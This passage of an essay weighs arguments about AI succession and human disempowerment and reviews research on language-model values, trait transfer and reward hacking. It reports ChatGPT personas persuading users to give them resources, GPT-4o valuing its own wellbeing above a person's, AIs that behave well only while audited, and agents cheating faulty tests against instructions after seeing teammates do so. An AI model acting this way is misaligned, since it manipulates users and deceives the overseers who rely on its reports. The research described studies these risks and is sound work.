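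Sutton's statements in 2026 are gentler. In *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a February talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he still calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urges people to embrace it. He adds that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that both should rest on decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AIs that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if the company succeeded, and he replied, "I don't think that's true at all". He expects the world to become more interesting for humans, though nobody asked him who would be in charge of it.

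Decentralised cooperation is the most attractive part of Sutton's view. People with different goals mostly manage to live together, and he thinks people and AIs could do the same. In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google supported him, saying that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a case, since humans have driven many species extinct, mostly unintentionally. People also get along partly because they are roughly equal in power, so nobody can ignore everyone else, but Sutton himself predicts in his fourth step that this equality will end.

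### People alive at the handover

In Singapore, Sutton said that people cooperate when their environment makes it rational, and that he wants a world in which AIs see cooperation as natural. Humans might have little to offer AIs that do everything better, so they would need some other protection. Hanson pictures humans as retirees protected by law and property rights. He calls this far from assured, and it would not help people without investments.

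In 2025, Kulveit and several colleagues described how such protections could fail without violence, through a process they called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as the economy, the state and culture stop depending on them. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives within each of the three could move it away from human preferences, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

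Hanson's retirees would depend on courts and officials to enforce their property rights. Governments now depend on people for taxes, work and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people content. That reason weakens once AIs do most of the work and generate most of the revenue. Legislators might then legally erode human holdings by taxing them more heavily or changing the rules in favour of more productive owners.

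The shared legal system that Hanson relies on is a weak safeguard, because states have often confiscated one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Today's pensioners are only a partly reassuring precedent, because although they no longer work, they still vote and their children are in the workforce.

Humans could lose influence without becoming poor. If their share of the economy fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times richer in total. But AIs could still outbid them for anything in fixed supply, such as land, and human wishes would have little effect on what the economy produced. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AIs could disempower people: by dominating them, by undermining their power to get what they want, and by playing the key role in determining humanity's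 future. Even retirees whose property was safe would be disempowered in the third way.

### Kulveit's objections

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit explains why successionist ideas spread, but he acknowledges that his explanation doesn't settle whether they are true. At most, it weakens one piece of evidence for them. If AI researchers have a motive to believe in a happy succession, the fact that some of them believe in it is weaker evidence that they are right.

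Ngo objected in the comments that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several examples. He still doubts that successionism spreads on its merits, because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses.

Kulveit's direct arguments against successionism are in a short appendix. One is that succession would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so AIs or their supporters would have to bring about succession by force or trickery, and neither would make it right. Kulveit also argues that it would betray our ancestors, which is less convincing, since they would have vetoed many things we are glad of. But the argument about legitimacy is a strong one against Sutton, who says himself that change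 should be voluntary. A popular vote for succession would not necessarily settle the matter, because AIs could sway the voters. Kulveit notes that some ChatGPT personas had already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and more capable systems will be more persuasive.

He also argues that replacing humanity might permanently destroy things we have not yet identified, because we understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly. Humans could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and might then choose some kind of handover. If succession is inevitable, waiting would not prevent it. Sutton would presumably answer that nobody can enforce the wait, but then his case for welcoming succession depends on the doubtful claim that states cannot coordinate.

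Finally, Kulveit accuses successionists of sliding from the claim that some form of succession may happen one day, and may even be desirable, to the bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Sutton is open to this charge. His four steps would establish only that AIs or augmented humans will take over, and he admits that this could turn out badly. Yet in Singapore he predicted that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good". His reasons for welcoming succession, pride in our creations and modesty about our own claims, would apply equally to a successor that loved knowledge and one that cared only about chess.

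## Whether what we value would survive

Hanson thinks AIs will keep roughly as much of what we value as our human descendants would have kept, which is his answer to the worry that our successors might care only about chess. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson argues that AIs will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will differ from us more than people hope.

### The human future without AI

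Hanson's 2023 argument about future humans rests on three assumptions: that human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown; that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy; and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as 1,000 years at today's rate. Someone who left school at the start would be in mid-career at the end, among people further from them in outlook than we are from people in the eleventh century, because change was slower than it is now for most of the past thousand years.

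Hanson concludes that even without AI, our default future was never aligned with our values, because of value drift. This is change in a society's values over generations that earlier generations did not choose and might not endorse. If it happened fast enough, it would sharpen the conflict between overlapping generations that he had described in 2012. He compares this with the scenario that frightens people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and kills everyone. Change would be faster in that scenario, which he finds implausible, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. The other main difference is that the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, and he doubts that this can matter so much.

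Hanson thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future, heightened by suspicion of an "other". He writes, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong terms for this attitude.

The fiftyfold figure does a lot of work here. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a series of debates in which Hanson gave some of the history behind it. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, but a few centuries ago it took 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago a quarter of a million. Growth fifty times faster than today's would double the economy every three and a half months or so. It is hard to imagine humans doing that without AI, and Hanson himself later predicted that innovation would stall for a long time if human-level AI did not arrive. The human future he compares with AI may therefore change much more slowly than his argument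 assumes. (He does expect groups like the Amish to inherit that future, which would be a large change of values in itself.)

Growth and values are also less closely linked than the argument requires. In one of the debates, Hanson said that most change today happens out of sight, whereas the same rate of change a hundred years ago disrupted people's lives more.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, put a more basic objection to Hanson. She suggested that the values that change are mostly instrumental, and that a core, such as experiencing happiness, has stayed much the same. Hanson replied that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. He also asked her how abstractly she wanted to describe what must survive. You might not mind losing a particular song if people still like hip hop, or hip hop if people still like music, or even music if people enjoy something similarly difficult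 and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. But some futures, such as one in which nobody enjoys anything, would fail at every level of abstraction.

### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will design them to do human jobs, and because laws and social pressure will constrain them as they do people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI could learn to do human jobs without coming to share human values. Employers mostly see conduct, so an accountant who loves honesty and one who fears an audit may look the same to them for years. The difference matters only once nobody can audit the books. Ngo's third premise also concerns this gap between conduct and values. Carlsmith adds that laws may not keep protecting humans if AIs hold most of the hard power.

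Hanson's best answer, in the debate with Grace, is that we make humans share our values in the same way. We put children in situations where they have to act as if they shared our values, and eventually they do. This describes much of upbringing fairly well, but children already have human brains and drives. The two sides disagree about whether the same pressure would produce the same result in a very different kind of mind.

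Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the claim about future humans. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much values have changed, but he accepts the claim for the sake of argument. If drift in human values would produce a world that was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it more, and no reason to accept losing it to AIs. People could steer it without fixing today's opinions permanently, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection.

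Most of us are glad that the ancient Greeks did not succeed in making our values more like theirs. But our gratitude doesn't show that the change was good, and neither would the gratitude of future digital minds. Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad once they had thought it through. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it is wrong and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. A change in values of that kind is progress, and there is no need to fear it.

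Hanson can't easily use this reassuring version, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. In his debate with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he said ancient people would dislike that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to authority, and care more for romance than for family duty. Mowshowitz thought most of them would come to accept these changes, since many of their customs served practical needs that no longer exist. If he is right, human history gives some reason for optimism about drift in human values. But if Hanson is right, and Aristotle would still be horrified after full reflection, it is unclear why anyone should imitate Aristotle's failure to prevent the change.

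Hanson does argue that control has drawbacks. He told Grace that a civilisation determined to stop its descendants from changing would have to stay in the solar system, where it would slowly decay. He doubted that delaying to gain more control would make much difference in the long run, and thought it unfair not to let descendants choose what they become. These are serious objections to freezing values for ever, but much weaker objections to choosing carefully what the first powerful AIs will value.

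### Comparing the losses

A commenter in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, an online forum thread, argued that the relevant comparison is between AI control and control by humans or by successors whom humans pick. To use invented numbers, suppose that a future people today would fully endorse on reflection is worth 100, and a future under misaligned AIs is worth 10. Succession by those AIs would lose 60 if drift in human values would otherwise leave a future worth 70, but only 2 if it would leave one worth 12.

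If Hanson's argument about human drift succeeds, it narrows the gap between the two numbers by lowering the higher one, not by raising the 10. And if careful steering could secure 50, even someone who expects drift to leave only 12 would gain far more from steering than from choosing the better of the other two options.

Opinions differ widely about how much of what we value would survive drift in human values. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past human cultures. He attributed this to how biological humans work, so he did not apply the same view to AIs.

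### How easily value breaks

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an argument for putting the number for AIs close to zero. His claim, the fragility of value, is that a future shaped by values missing even one part of ours could be nearly worthless to us. He wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters," a line Carlsmith quotes in another essay in his series.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but never got bored might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any intelligent being needs boredom because it has to try new things to find out what works. He argues that most goal-directed agents would explore only as much as was useful and then stick with the best option they had found, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake because of an accident of evolution.

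Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pursuits we could never follow. He is not defending human bodies or customs, so the charge of "othering" does not describe his view well. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if something that wants it is in control, and wanting it is itself a human value.

Carlsmith traces the worry to a problem researchers call extremal Goodhart, in which a measure that tracks what you want among ordinary options may stop tracking it at the extremes. Sweetness may be a decent guide to which ordinary meals a child will enjoy, but the sweetest possible meal is a bowl of sugar, which the child probably wouldn't enjoy. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong values might behave well in familiar situations, but if it had the power to rearrange whole galaxies, it might choose an arrangement that scores best by its standard and has almost no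 value by ours.

The argument may prove too much. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss. If slight differences in values are enough to destroy what we value, most humans threaten each other's futures as much as AIs do, which is close to what Hanson has long said. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks plenty of humans would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips, and if so, value can survive some differences. Grace has also pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather particular kinds of difference. A mind without boredom lacks something large, so that example doesn't show that every small error would be as bad.

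The argument also assumes that somebody will optimise the universe extremely hard for one set of values. Hanson calls the paperclip outcome a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary environment would favour. But competition could still remove things we care about, possibly including consciousness, without turning everything into paperclips.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a very rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Grace raised a similar worry with Hanson. He answered that customers who care whether AIs have experiences would pay more for ones that do, perhaps 5 per cent more for a cook or a chauffeur. She thought people might prefer AIs that don't. But Hanson himself says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, so customers could pay only for the appearance of it. He suggests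 that real experience may be the cheapest way to produce that appearance, but language models already talk fluently about feelings, and nobody knows whether they have any.

### What a good successor would need

Some people who worry about AI think the right AIs could be acceptable heirs. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), says he could side with either Page or Musk depending on what the AIs were like. He would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. AIs are more likely to share our interest in science than in art. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps with making paperclips, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

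Alexander also wants a successor that does not take over by force. If an alien fleet came to kill us for the Earth's resources, he thinks even Page would fight back, and it would be odd to call that speciesism. He doubts that merging with AIs would solve the problem. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. The "augmented humans" in Sutton's forecast might last a similarly short time.

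In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a stricter test: whether it would be good for an AI to get what it wants. He warned against confusing this with whether the AI can suffer or flourish. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the world. To people who compare AIs to children, he replied that corporations are an equally good comparison, so we might picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit.

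Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least 90. He guessed, very tentatively, that a flourishing unaligned AI would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, and thought that further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90. On his central guess, a typical unaligned AI falls far short of his standard. He thought that some might meet it, for example a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation and had shown itself to be kind. Even so, he preferred aligned AI because it would leave people time to decide what they want before doing anything irreversible.

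*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to this line of thought, suggests that low estimates of that value often come from a stereotype of unaligned AIs as alien minds with more or less random goals. The objection is reasonable for systems that learn from human writing, and researchers have begun to examine what such systems pick up from it.

### What today's AIs pick up

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

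P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more the AI behaves as if it had a single scale of values. It predicted larger models' choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest. Larger models also had more similar values to one another, which the researchers tentatively put down to overlapping training data.

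This partly supports Hanson, since AIs trained on our culture seem to acquire preferences from it. But nobody meant to pass on some of these preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models, however, mostly disliked gaining power by coercion.

Later work casts doubt on how settled these preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a critique of *Utility Engineering*, reports that GPT-4o valued lives of all nationalities equally when given a neutral option. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, placing the questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes held up, but the rates at which models traded one outcome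 for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about twenty-five for one, or four for one.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a different test. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote a sequence of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent chooser should never pick an outcome less often after it has improved. GPT-5.4 passed for 41 per cent of the sequences, or 59 per cent when it could reason first, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better with or without reasoning. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also finds that such inconsistencies follow patterns and are more than noise around one ranking.

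These results weaken both the picture of AIs with one fixed alien goal and Hanson's picture of AIs as reliable carriers of our values, though people are inconsistent too. The experiments all recorded answers to hypothetical questions, so they can't show what an AI would do if it no longer needed human approval.

Hanson's argument also requires AIs to pass our values on to later AIs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass between models in ways nobody would notice by reading the training data. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method, the researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes became fond of cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model.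 The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so it may not be a general feature of how AIs learn. Where the effect does occur, it is hard to supervise, and the inheritance of a liking for cats is weak evidence about whether something as complicated as a sense of justice would survive many generations of copying.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AIs influence each other while they work, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test and allowed agents to report the fault. In one widely used setup, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. Among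 agents who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, 34 per cent still cheated, although the reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

This is roughly the kind of cultural transmission Hanson has in mind, and it spread a practice that humans had explicitly forbidden. It doesn't show that AIs would hand such habits down for long, because the models' weights never changed and the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Good conduct could also spread. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests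 that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, whether AIs keep a human rule depends partly on the deliberate shaping of values that Hanson distrusts.
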